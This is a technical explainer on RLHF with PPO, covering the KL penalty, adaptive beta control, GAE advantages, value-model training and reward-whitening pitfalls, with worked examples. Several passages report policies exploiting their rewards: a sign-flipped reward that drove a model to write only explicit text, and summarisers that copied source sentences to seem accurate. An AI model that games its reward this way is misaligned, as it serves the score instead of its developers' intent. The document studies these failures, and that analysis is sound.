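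While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This flip alone would usually have produced incoherent text, because the KL penalty would have become a bonus for drifting from natural language. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL term, so it remained a penalty, and the policy stayed close to natural language while it pursued the lowest scores. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The KL penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop the policy from optimising a score with the wrong sign.

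### Adjusting β towards a target

Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, even with the same $\beta$, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let $\beta$ vary. After each batch, a controller compares the measured divergence $D$ with the target $D^*$ and changes $\beta$ by a small percentage:

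$$\beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + K_\beta\, e)\,\beta, \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D}{D^*} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)$$

Ziegler and colleagues set $K_\beta$ to 0.1, and $D$ is the divergence from the reference model. (Hugging Face's notes refer to "the previous policy" at this point, which would be a different quantity.)

For the style tasks, the code starts with a $\beta$ of 0.15 and a target of 6 nats. If the responses in a batch average 9 nats, the error is 50%, which the clip cuts to 20%, so $\beta$ rises by 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, to 0.153. At 6.6 nats, the error is 10%, and $\beta$ rises by 1% to 0.1515. Below the target, the same rule lowers $\beta$, which lets the policy move further away.

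The code replaces $K_\beta$ with the number of responses in the batch divided by a "horizon" of 10,000. For the batches of 1,024 responses in the paper's style tasks, this is 0.102, close to the published value. Halving the batch size would halve each correction, keeping the speed of adjustment per response the same.

$\beta$ can change by at most 2% per batch, so it can double in 35 batches, or about 36,000 of the two million responses in a full run. The divergence is zero at the start of a run, so the controller first lowers $\beta$ and begins to raise it only when the policy has passed the target. In the reproduction's logs, subtracting the total from the score and dividing by the summed log-ratio gives the $\beta$ in force for each sample. It is about 0.165 for a sentiment run and 0.37 for a descriptiveness run, although both started at 0.15.

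Such differences are to be expected. For a given $\beta$, the optimum lies where the curve of best achievable score against divergence has slope $\beta$, so that one more nat would add as much to the penalty as to the score. A controller that holds the divergence at 6 nats in effect adjusts $\beta$ to match the slope there, which depends on the task and the reward model. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, later practice went back to a small fixed $\beta$ or dropped the penalty, though the training library verl still includes an adaptive controller with a horizon.

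### What the policy gains by moving away

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of books, then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens to continue. They examined the trade-off between score and divergence on a smaller, 124-million-parameter model, with the review classifier as the reward. Since the reward was known, they could compare the trained policies with the theoretical optimum, the reference probabilities multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$. They estimated the optimum's average score by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by that factor.

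The score rose as they allowed a larger divergence, but the samples became less natural. In the two-answer film review example, the score also rises with the divergence. The reference model's average score is 0.20. At $\beta$ = 1, the optimum has an average score of 0.40 and a divergence of 0.11 nats. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the score is almost 1.00 and the divergence is 1.61 nats. The average gain is about 1.9 points per nat between the reference model and the optimum at $\beta$ = 1, and 0.4 points per nat from there to $\beta$ = 0.1.

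After two million continuations, the length of the main runs, the trained policies were still well short of the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap, so PPO with this reward did move towards the distribution that the theory predicts, at least for a small model and short texts. At larger divergences the policies' scores kept rising, but the researchers could no longer estimate the optimum, because the continuations that are likely under the optimal policy are too rare among samples from the reference model. A divergence of 8 nats roughly corresponds to text 3,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and 20 nats to text almost 500 million times as likely.

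Ziegler and colleagues also used this setting to test the reward model. They simulated labellers who always picked the continuation with the highest classifier score, and trained a reward model on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons, a policy trained on this reward model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier.

### What people preferred

Real labellers then judged the style tasks, with a target of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. For each comparison, Ziegler and colleagues took 1,024 excerpts and counted how often a majority of three labellers preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from 5,000 human comparisons:

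| Compared with | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| the model before reinforcement learning | 88% | 86% |
| a policy trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| a policy trained with 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |
| a policy with comparisons collected throughout training | 50% | 48% |

Training on 5,000 comparisons gave a large gain, and training on 20,000 added little or nothing. The reward model in the last row learned only from the reference model's continuations, yet it worked as well as one that labellers kept updating with the policy's latest text. This is consistent with the penalty acting as a safeguard by keeping the policy's text within the range the reward model could judge, but Ziegler and colleagues suggest another reason, that style tasks need very little data.

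The researchers gave no error bars for these percentages because they could not estimate how much results vary between training runs. Labellers agreed with one another on only 38% of the four-way sentiment choices, compared with 25% for random picks. The same labelling company supplied both the training data and the final evaluations, so a high percentage shows that the policy learned what these labellers choose, which may not be what the researchers wanted.

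For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to write up to 75 tokens, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Labellers preferred summaries from the policies trained with 60,000 comparisons to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. But these policies had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source in 98% of cases for news and 71% for Reddit, and they lost narrowly to a program that returned the first three sentences. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledges that the company had asked labellers only to ensure accuracy, and that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the trained policy accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the model before training.

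The KL penalty applied throughout but did not prevent this. The untrained model already copied some of the time, and once a copied sentence has begun, the reference model can probably predict the next word easily too. Copied text would then have small log-ratios and incur little penalty, much like the chains of carbon atoms in the molecule experiment.

The behaviour changed far more when Ziegler and colleagues first trained the model to imitate human summaries and then applied reinforcement learning. The share of copied sentences was only 30% for news and 6% for Reddit. Labellers preferred the copying policy's summaries to these 74% of the time for news and 80% for Reddit. The researchers also found fewer of the new summaries accurate, 20 of 30 for news and 11 of 30 for Reddit.

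## From per-token rewards to returns and advantages

The four-token response has rewards of −0.05, 0.02, −0.10 and 0.99. Summing the rewards from each token to the end, without discounting, gives returns of 0.86, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.99. The returns are nearly equal because each includes the final score of 1.0, which far outweighs the penalties. If the policy gradient used these returns directly, it would give all four tokens a similar push upwards, even if most responses to this prompt scored 2.0.

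The update needs a baseline, so Ziegler and colleagues trained a value model along with the policy, as an extra output layer on the same network. PPO combines the value model's predictions with the rewards using generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analysed GAE in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) and tested it on simulated robots learning to walk, though they trace the formula back to 1998.

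### What the value model has to predict

The value of a prefix is the expected return from that point on. Without discounting, the return from token $t$ is the score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratios of token $t$ and everything after it. Taking the average over the ways the policy might finish the response gives

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\mid s_t\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t}^{T} k_j \,\Big|\, s_t\Big]$$

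The second expectation is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model over the rest of the response, by the chain rule for KL divergence. The value model therefore has to predict the expected score minus the expected sum of the remaining penalties.

The value can be well below the expected score. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 6 nats and $\beta$ is 0.15, the value before the first token is 0.9 below the expected score, which is almost one standard deviation of the reference model's scores. On average, the gap shrinks over the course of the response because fewer penalties remain. It is zero in the first batch of training and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

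When the policy is optimal ($\pi^*$), this value equals the soft value from KL control. In the film review example with "A fine mess" and $\beta$ = 1, the optimal policy writes "A fine film" 32% of the time, so its expected score is 0.32. Subtracting its divergence from the reference model, 0.09 nats, gives the prompt's soft value of 0.23.

Because returns include later penalties, a token's advantage depends on the penalties of the tokens that follow it as well as its own. Suppose the policy chooses with equal probability between two tokens, both with a log-ratio of zero, and both lead to responses that score 1.0. The later log-ratios add up to 0.2 on average after the first token and 3.0 after the second, perhaps because the second opens a phrase that the reference model would rarely continue in the same way. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the expected returns are 0.98 and 0.70. The value before the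 choice is their average, 0.84, so the advantages are 0.14 and −0.14. Training makes the second token less likely, although its own penalty is zero and its responses score just as well. Leaving out the later penalties would give the wrong gradient for the KL divergence, which matters in the dispute over where to put the penalty.

The baseline already includes the average future KL penalty, so the penalty lowers a token's advantage only if the total from that token on is larger than average for the same prefix. A policy that has drifted far from the reference model may receive a penalty at nearly every token, but this steady penalty lowers the values without lowering any particular token's advantage.

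### One-step errors

Suppose that the value model predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 for the prefixes before tokens 1 to 4. After the last token no rewards remain, so the value there is zero. The one-step error compares each prediction with what the next token brings:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The prediction before token 1 is 0.5. Token 1 has a reward of −0.05, and the prediction after it is 0.6. These sum to 0.55, so the one-step error is 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05. For token 2, the error is 0.02 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.18. The errors for tokens 3 and 4 are 0.30 and 0.19.

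This is the formula for the advantage, with predictions in place of true values. If the predictions are wrong, the one-step error is wrong too, and one remedy is to wait. Instead of relying on the prediction after one token, an estimate can include the actual rewards of the next $k$ tokens and only then fall back on a prediction:

$$\hat{A}^{(k)}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

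For token 1, the estimates with one to four steps are 0.05, −0.13, 0.17 and 0.36. They disagree even about the sign. GAE takes a weighted average of all of them, in which each extra step multiplies the weight by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\big(\hat{A}^{(1)}_t + \lambda \hat{A}^{(2)}_t + \lambda^2 \hat{A}^{(3)}_t + \cdots\big)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the first three estimates have weights of 0.050, 0.048 and 0.045. The response ends after four tokens, so any longer estimate would equal the fourth, which gets the remaining weight, 0.857. The weighted average is 0.313.

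Nobody computes it this way. As Schulman and colleagues show, each $k$-step estimate is a sum of one-step errors, and the weighted average collapses to

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$$

A program can therefore start at the last token and work backwards:

```
next_value = 0
next_advantage = 0
for t from T down to 1:
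    error     = reward[t] + gamma * next_value - value[t]
    adv[t]    = error + gamma * lam * next_advantage
    target[t] = adv[t] + value[t]      # for training the value model
    next_value     = value[t]
    next_advantage = adv[t]
```

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, token 4 has an advantage of 0.19. Token 3 has an advantage of 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.19, or about 0.481, and the same calculation then gives the advantages for tokens 2 and 1.

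| Token | Reward | Value before | Return | One-step error | Advantage, $\lambda$ = 1 | Advantage, $\lambda$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.91 | −0.18 | 0.31 | 0.276 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.190 |

Token 3 has the lowest reward and the highest advantage. Its penalty of 0.10 is small compared with the rise in the prediction from 0.4 to 0.8.

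Library code runs the same loop over a whole batch, where responses differ in length and padding fills the gaps. verl leaves the next value and the next advantage unchanged at padding positions and at any text inside the response that the policy didn't write, such as tool output. Otherwise, the loop would compute errors for tokens that the policy never chose. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, warns of a related bug in which a program adds the score at the end of the padded row instead of at the last generated token. This bug is hard to notice because training still runs.

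### Return minus value

With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, the advantage is the plain sum of the one-step errors from token $t$ to the end:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T}\big(r_j + V(s_{j+1}) - V(s_j)\big) = \sum_{j=t}^{T} r_j + V(s_{T+1}) - V(s_t) = G_t - V(s_t)$$

The sum adds each intermediate value prediction once and subtracts it once, so these predictions cancel. The value after the last token is zero, which leaves the return minus the first prediction. For token 1, the advantage is 0.86 − 0.5 = 0.36, as in the table.

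Now subtract the advantage of the following token. Since $G_t = r_t + G_{t+1}$,

$$\hat{A}_t - \hat{A}_{t+1} = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Two neighbouring advantages thus differ by the one-step error, which is the reward plus the change in value between them. In the table, the one-step error of token 2 is 0.31 − 0.49 = −0.18. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation in *TPPO* for tasks with a reward only at the end, where the difference is only the change in value. With a penalty in the reward, the difference also includes $-\beta k_t$.

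The score cancels out of the difference because it raises or lowers all the advantages in a response together. The differences from one token to the next come from the value model's predictions and, to a small extent, the penalties. Credit for individual tokens is therefore only as accurate as the changes in those predictions, and Wang and colleagues found that in mathematical reasoning, value models' predictions changed in the right direction only about half the time.

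### What λ trades

An estimate can be wrong because of variance, which is scatter around the correct average and shrinks with more samples, or because of bias, which is an error in the average itself. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful because it can lead training to settle on a poor policy no matter how many samples it uses.

Suppose first that the value model is exact. Appending a token has only one possible outcome, so the one-step error is the token's true advantage. The errors of later tokens average zero whichever token came before, because the value of the new prefix already accounts for everything expected to follow, so including them only adds noise from later choices. If the values in the table were exact, token 2 would be a poor choice, with a true advantage of −0.18. At $\lambda$ = 1 its estimate is 0.31, because the policy followed it with two good tokens, and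 training on this sample would make a poor token more likely. The noise would average out over many continuations from the same prefix, but a batch usually contains only one.

Now suppose that one prediction is wrong, and the prefix after token 2 is worth 0.75 instead of the predicted 0.4. Token 2 was then a good choice, with a true advantage of 0.02 + 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.17. At $\lambda$ = 0 the estimate is −0.18 however many continuations are sampled, so the token keeps losing probability until the value model improves. At $\lambda$ = 1 the wrong prediction cancels, and the average over many continuations is the correct 0.17. At $\lambda$ = 0.95 the average is 0.15.

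That small loss follows a general rule. Collecting the terms of the GAE sum for $\gamma$ = 1 gives

$$\hat{A}_t = -V(s_t) + \sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l r_{t+l} + (1-\lambda)\sum_{j\ge 1}\lambda^{j-1}V(s_{t+j})$$

An error in the next prediction has a weight of $1-\lambda$, or 5% at $\lambda$ = 0.95, and errors in later predictions have smaller weights. An error in $V(s_t)$ itself has full weight but causes no bias, because it is the same for every token the policy might choose there and acts as a baseline. Errors in the predictions after $V(s_t)$ cause bias only if they differ on average from one choice of token to another.

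One such error at 5% does little harm, but a value model may make the same mistake at many prefixes in a row. Suppose a token raises the expected score by 0.3, but the predictions don't reflect this until the score arrives 20 tokens later. The improvement then appears only in the one-step error at the end. GAE multiplies it by $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36, when computing the token's advantage, so the token gets credit for 0.11 of the 0.3.

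The first batch of a 2019 run is an extreme case. According to Hugging Face, the weights and bias of the value layer start at zero, so the model predicts zero for every prefix. That is a reasonable first guess, because normalisation gives the reference model's responses an average score of zero. The KL penalties are also zero at this point. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the last of 24 tokens therefore has an advantage equal to the score, and the first has 31% of it. When a value model doesn't distinguish good prefixes from bad ones, $\lambda$ acts as a discount and gives later tokens more credit because of their position alone.

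The discount factor $\gamma$ appears in the same place in the formula as $\lambda$, but setting $\gamma$ below 1 changes how the value is defined and biases the gradient even if the value model is exact. Schulman and colleagues suggest this is probably why the best $\lambda$ in their tests was much lower than the best $\gamma$.

They also describe GAE as two changes to the rewards. The first replaces each reward with its one-step error. If the values are exact, this moves the whole effect of a choice to the moment of the choice, leaving no expected effect for later steps. The second discounts the new rewards by $\gamma\lambda$ to cut off noise from distant tokens. Errors more than about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps ahead then count for little. At $\lambda$ = 0.95 and $\gamma$ = 1, that is 20 tokens, which is close to the length of the 24-token continuations of 2019 but a tiny part of the reasoning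 texts that later led researchers to reconsider how to set $\lambda$.

The experimental evidence for setting $\lambda$ just below 1 comes from robot control tasks. In 21 runs of a task of balancing a pole on a cart, Schulman and colleagues saw the fastest improvement with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.98. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99. A four-legged robot also did best with a value model and $\lambda$ = 0.96, but for a robot learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 gave roughly the same results. Schulman and colleagues found that $\lambda$ = 0 caused too much bias and performed poorly.

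These robots received a reward every hundredth of a second for their speed or head height, which gave the value model plenty to learn from. In RLHF the penalty applies at every token but the score only once, so the results don't carry over directly. The usual $\lambda$ for language models seems to be mostly carried over from earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues left it at the default of their PPO code without reporting the value. Lambert lists 0.95 as typical, and NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* uses the same number.

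### Training the value model

The value model learns from the same batch as the policy. For each prefix, its target is the advantage plus the old prediction, and its loss is the squared difference between the new prediction and the target:

$$\hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t), \qquad L_V = \big(V(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\big)^2$$

At $\lambda$ = 1, the advantage is the return minus the old prediction, so adding that prediction back gives the return, and the targets are 0.86, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.99. At $\lambda$ = 0.95, the targets are 0.813, 0.876, 0.881 and 0.990, which mix actual rewards with the model's earlier predictions. verl and other libraries call the targets "returns" in both cases, although for $\lambda$ below 1 they are not the returns $G_t$. Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target on their robots and noticed no difference in performance.

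The KL penalties are part of the rewards and therefore part of the value model's targets, so the model learns to predict the score minus future penalties as a single quantity. When $\beta$ or the policy changes, the targets change too, and the model has to learn the new ones.

The advantages must use the predictions the value model made before training on the batch. If it trained first and fitted this response perfectly, it would predict 0.86, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.99. The one-step error for token 1 would then be −0.05 + 0.91 − 0.86 = 0, and the other three errors would also be zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the response. Schulman and colleagues use this extreme case to explain why they update the value model last.

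NVIDIA's training loop updates the value model before the policy. This doesn't break the rule, because the program has already computed the advantages from the original predictions and keeps them fixed for all passes over the batch. The targets stay fixed too. Lambert's code explicitly blocks gradients from flowing through them, because otherwise the optimiser could reduce the loss by moving the targets towards the predictions.

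The 2019 code also clips the value model's updates, much as PPO clips the policy's. In the version that Lambert describes, the program also computes the squared error with the new prediction restricted to a range around the old one, and uses the larger of the two errors. For example, token 3 has an old prediction of 0.4, a target of 0.881 and a range of 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 0.6, the restricted prediction stays at 0.6 and has the larger error. That error no longer depends on the weights, so this prefix stops contributing a gradient until the next batch.

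The harm from setting $\lambda$ below 1 depends on how accurate the value model's predictions are, so it is useful to measure their accuracy. NVIDIA logs the explained variance, which is one minus the variance of the prediction errors divided by the variance of the targets. Perfect predictions give 1, and a model that predicts the same number everywhere gives 0. A low value suggests that the advantages contain little reliable information about individual tokens. A high value is less conclusive, because a model could get one by distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones while missing the differences within a response. NVIDIA's software can also train the value model alone for the first few batches, so that the policy's first updates don't depend on untrained predictions.

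### From the advantage to the update

At the first gradient step on a batch, PPO's probability ratio is 1, and each token contributes its advantage times $\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ to the gradient. The sign of the advantage determines whether the step pushes the token's probability up or down, and its size determines how strongly. At $\lambda$ = 0.95, token 3 has an advantage of 0.481, so it gets about two and a half times the weight of token 4, which has an advantage of 0.190. The change in a token's probability also depends on the other tokens in the batch, because their probabilities all depend on the same model parameters.

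All four advantages in the example are positive, so the update pushes up the probability of every token in the response. Many programs first whiten the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which can reverse an advantage's sign. If the mean were 0.3, token 2's advantage of 0.276 would become slightly negative, and the update would push its probability down even though the token is estimated to be better than the policy's average choice at that point. verl computes the value targets before whitening, so they keep the scale of the rewards.

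Suppose the policy gave token 3 a probability of 0.30 when it generated the response. With clipping at $\epsilon$ = 0.2, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 0.36. This limit would be the same for an advantage of 0.05, but the policy would approach it more slowly. In the robot tests of the original PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues found an average score of 0.82 at $\epsilon$ = 0.2, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3.

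In a typical run, few tokens' probability ratios move far enough on one batch to be clipped. In the early updates of OpenAI's 2019 code, Hugging Face found ratios between 0.74 and 1.23, with clipping active for about 0.5% of tokens. When Hugging Face switched to PyTorch's version of the same optimiser, which takes larger steps early in training, the ratios ranged from 0.40 to 1.81, and clipping affected 2% of tokens. In its TRL documentation, Hugging Face advises that the ratio should stay around 1, and treats values such as 2.0 or 0.1 as signs that the updates are too drastic.

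If token 3 reaches a probability of 0.36, its penalty in the next batch is 0.118 instead of 0.10. The value of the prefix before the token also changes, because the policy now chooses the token more often and the expected return includes its benefits and its penalty. The token's next advantage is therefore likely to be smaller, even if the score is again 1.0.

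## 2020 to 2024: details that change the effective reward

After 2019, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta moved on to summaries and chat assistants, and all three kept the 2019 reward formula. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and three later projects followed their method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant trained at Anthropic, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's chat models. A dash in the table means that the paper doesn't give the setting in its account of PPO training.

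| Project | Value model | β | γ | λ | Score before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | separate, started from the reward model | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | shifted so that human-written summaries average 0 |
| InstructGPT | separate, started from the reward model | 0.02 | 1 | – | shifted so that human-written answers average 0 |
| Anthropic's assistant | – | 0.001 | 1 | – | used as it is |
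| Llama 2-Chat | – | 0.01 (7 and 13 billion parameters), 0.005 (34 and 70 billion) | – | – | whitened |

The InstructGPT paper also uses $\gamma = 27.8$ as the weight of an extra loss for predicting ordinary pretraining text, not as a discount factor. Ouyang and colleagues added this loss because their first policies had become worse at standard language tests.

In 2019 the value model was an extra output layer on the policy. Stiennon and colleagues made it a separate network because they found that its updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. In their comparison, separate networks reached clearly higher rewards but used more memory. A separate value network can also start as a copy of the reward model, though this later caused problems on long responses. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter value model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy,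 partly because 175-billion-parameter reward models were unstable in training, which made them poor starting points for the value model.

### What a value of β means

The coefficients in the table differ by a factor of 50, but comparing them requires knowing the scale of the scores. In the first three projects, a response that scored one point higher than another had a 73% chance of being preferred. A divergence of 20 nats would reduce the reward by 1 point in the summarisation project, 0.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.02 points for Anthropic's assistant. Bai and colleagues usually saw divergences below 100 nats, so their penalty was usually below 0.1 points. A 0.1-point lead would raise the chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

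Reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ in the spread of their scores, which changes how strongly a given $\beta$ restrains the policy. In 2024, Hugging Face reproduced the summarisation project with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. On held-out summaries, the reward models' scores had average standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 respectively. Relative to the spread of the scores, the same $\beta$ is therefore about 40% stronger with the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model than with the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

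Meta's reward models gave scores between 0 and 1. Meta inverted the sigmoid to recover unbounded scores, whitened them, and then subtracted the penalty. *Llama 2* describes the whitening as important for stability and for balancing the score with the penalty. Each nat of divergence then lowers the reward by a fixed fraction of the scores' standard deviation. If the whitening uses each batch's own statistics, the penalty in raw points changes during training, weakening as the policy's responses become more alike in score. At $\beta$ = 0.01, a nat lowers the reward by 0.02 raw points when the standard deviation is 2, but by only 0.01 once it has fallen to 1.

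### Reading the score at the right token

Hugging Face's two reproductions, of the 2019 code in 2023 and of the summarisation project in 2024, contain many details that the original papers pass over. One is the exact position of the score. Hugging Face prints a reward model's outputs at the last tokens of a summary that closes with "leave me alone?":

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | end of text |
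|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Only the last number is a score. In every response the team examined, the outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative. A program that reads one token too early would give this summary 0.24 instead of 0.65, and one that reads two tokens too early would give it −1.83.

The padding tokens that fill out shorter responses make this mistake easy. Hugging Face's program finds the first padding token and steps back by one. Many programmers also use the end-of-text token for padding, to avoid adding a new token to the vocabulary. The first match is then the end-of-text token that ends the response, so stepping back by one gives the output at the question mark.

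Using the end-of-text token as padding does more damage in the supervised training that comes before reinforcement learning. That training ignores padding, so it would also ignore the end-of-text token, and the model would never learn to stop. Hugging Face warns that models trained this way often keep writing summary text indefinitely.

Hugging Face has given conflicting accounts of where OpenAI's summarisation code reads the reward-model score. According to its 2023 notes, the code reads the score one token before the end-of-text token. Its 2024 reproduction reads the score at the end-of-text token and attributes the same choice to OpenAI. Either position can work if the reward model was trained there. Bai and colleagues appended a special end-of-context token to every sample and trained their reward model to predict the score at that token.

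Padding also affects the computed values. Programs usually pad prompts on the left when generating text, and pad the prompt and response together on the right when training the reward model. In both cases they must mask the padding and number the real tokens as if it weren't there. When this was done correctly, switching the padding side changed the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's scores by only 0.0005 on average. But according to a comment in Hugging Face's 2023 code, generation collapsed when the program passed corrected position numbers to a library function that already corrects them.

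### Responses that never end

A response that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token has no valid score, because the reward model was never trained to score unfinished text. The 2019 code gave a fixed score of −1 to continuations without a full stop in the right place. Hugging Face suspects that OpenAI did the same for summaries without an end-of-text token, and used this rule in its reproduction. The rule gives every response a defined score and is meant to discourage long responses.

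A score of −1 for an unfinished summary deters a policy only if its finished summaries score higher. In 2019, −1 was one standard deviation below the reference model's average. In the summarisation project, zero is the average for human-written summaries, and a policy's early summaries can score far below that. Hugging Face prints two from its 1-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, which score −3.4 and −4.0. A policy that writes summaries like these would gain more than two points by leaving them unfinished. After training, the corresponding summaries score 2.9 and 1.3, so −1 is then a penalty. Hugging Face's policies did learn to end their summaries, probably helped by supervised training in which every example ended properly.

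A constant added to every score normally cancels in the advantages. It no longer cancels when unfinished responses get a fixed substitute score, because the constant isn't added to those responses. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation instead recommends subtracting a fixed amount from an unfinished response's score, and its example command uses 1.0. This still works if all the scores shift, but it relies on a score that the reward model was never trained to get right, although such scores tend to be low anyway.

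### Whitening rewards while keeping their mean

The 2019 code whitens the per-token rewards before it computes advantages. It subtracts the mean $m$ of all the rewards in a minibatch, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and then adds the mean back:

$$r'_t = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m = \frac{r_t}{s} + m\Big(1 - \frac{1}{s}\Big)$$

As the right-hand side shows, when the function keeps the mean, it rescales the rewards and also adds the same number to each one. Suppose the four-token response is the whole batch. Its rewards have a mean of 0.215 and a standard deviation of 0.449, so the added number is 0.215 × (1 − 2.225), or about −0.26.

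| Token | Reward | Divided by $s$ only | Whitened, mean kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.37 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 2.20 | 1.94 |

Whitening turns token 2's small positive reward into a clearly negative one.

In the 2019 style tasks, this did no harm. Every response had 24 tokens, so with no discounting, the offset adds −0.26 × 24 to the return from the first token, −0.26 × 23 to the return from the second, and so on. These amounts depend only on the position, not on which token the policy chooses there, so the value model can learn them and they cancel out of the advantages.

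When responses can end at any point, the offset acts as an unintended penalty on each token, because the policy can avoid all later offsets by producing the end-of-text token. A response with four more tokens loses an extra 1.05. Since a score of 1.0 becomes 2.22 after rescaling, this equals a loss of 0.47 points of the original score.

The offset that whitening adds to each token's reward can also be positive. In a 30-token summary, most rewards are close to zero and one includes the score, so the standard deviation over tokens is below 1 unless scores are typically larger than about 5 in size. When it is below 1, the offset has the opposite sign to the mean reward, so whitening favours longer responses while the average total reward is negative and shorter ones once it becomes positive. The arbitrary zero point of the score therefore matters here too.

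Hugging Face trained its summarisation models with and without reward whitening. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred less often. At equal lengths, the two versions did about equally well. A negative offset would produce this pattern, and the trained policies' positive scores make such an offset likely, but the experiment did not test it separately.

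Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean would avoid the problem. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would make it worse, since the offset in the example would be −0.48.

The size of the offset also depends on how a program computes the variance. TensorFlow, which the 2019 code uses, divides the sum of squares by the number of values, while PyTorch by default divides by one less than that number. With only four tokens, PyTorch's default would change the offset from −0.26 to −0.20, but with thousands of tokens the difference is negligible. Padding can have a larger effect. If the calculation included four padding positions as zeros, the standard deviation would fall from 0.45 to 0.34, so the scale of the rewards would depend on how much the responses varied in length.

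### Whitening advantages

The 2019 code then whitens the advantages too, this time without restoring the mean. This divides the contributions of the score and the KL penalties by the same number, so the balance set by $\beta$ doesn't change. With $\lambda$ = 0.95, token 1 of the example has an advantage of 0.313. The score contributes 0.857, the KL penalties contribute −0.130, and the value predictions account for the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation of the four advantages, 0.106, turns the first two contributions into 8.11 and −1.23. The score's contribution is still 6.6 times as large as the penalties'.

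This holds only if the penalty is part of the reward. If a program adds the penalty to the loss separately, whitening multiplies only the score term by about 9.5, which makes the penalty much weaker relative to the score. The same $\beta$ can therefore give a stronger penalty in one program than in another, even if both whiten their advantages the same way.

Subtracting the mean advantage does not penalize length. The program subtracts the mean after summing the rewards, so the constant does not accumulate from token to token. It acts like any other baseline, except that each sample slightly affects the batch mean.

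Whitening advantages has a different drawback. As a policy nears the optimum, the true advantages shrink towards zero and the estimates become mostly noise. Whitening scales that noise back up to unit variance, so the updates don't shrink on their own. A decreasing learning rate helps, and both the 2019 code and the 2024 reproduction use one.

### When the measured KL divergence turns negative

Early in a run, when the policy has barely changed, the average log-ratio over a batch may dip below zero by chance. If it stays negative, the program is probably drawing tokens from one distribution and computing their log-probabilities under another.

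Let $q$ be the distribution that the tokens really come from. The expected log-ratio is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

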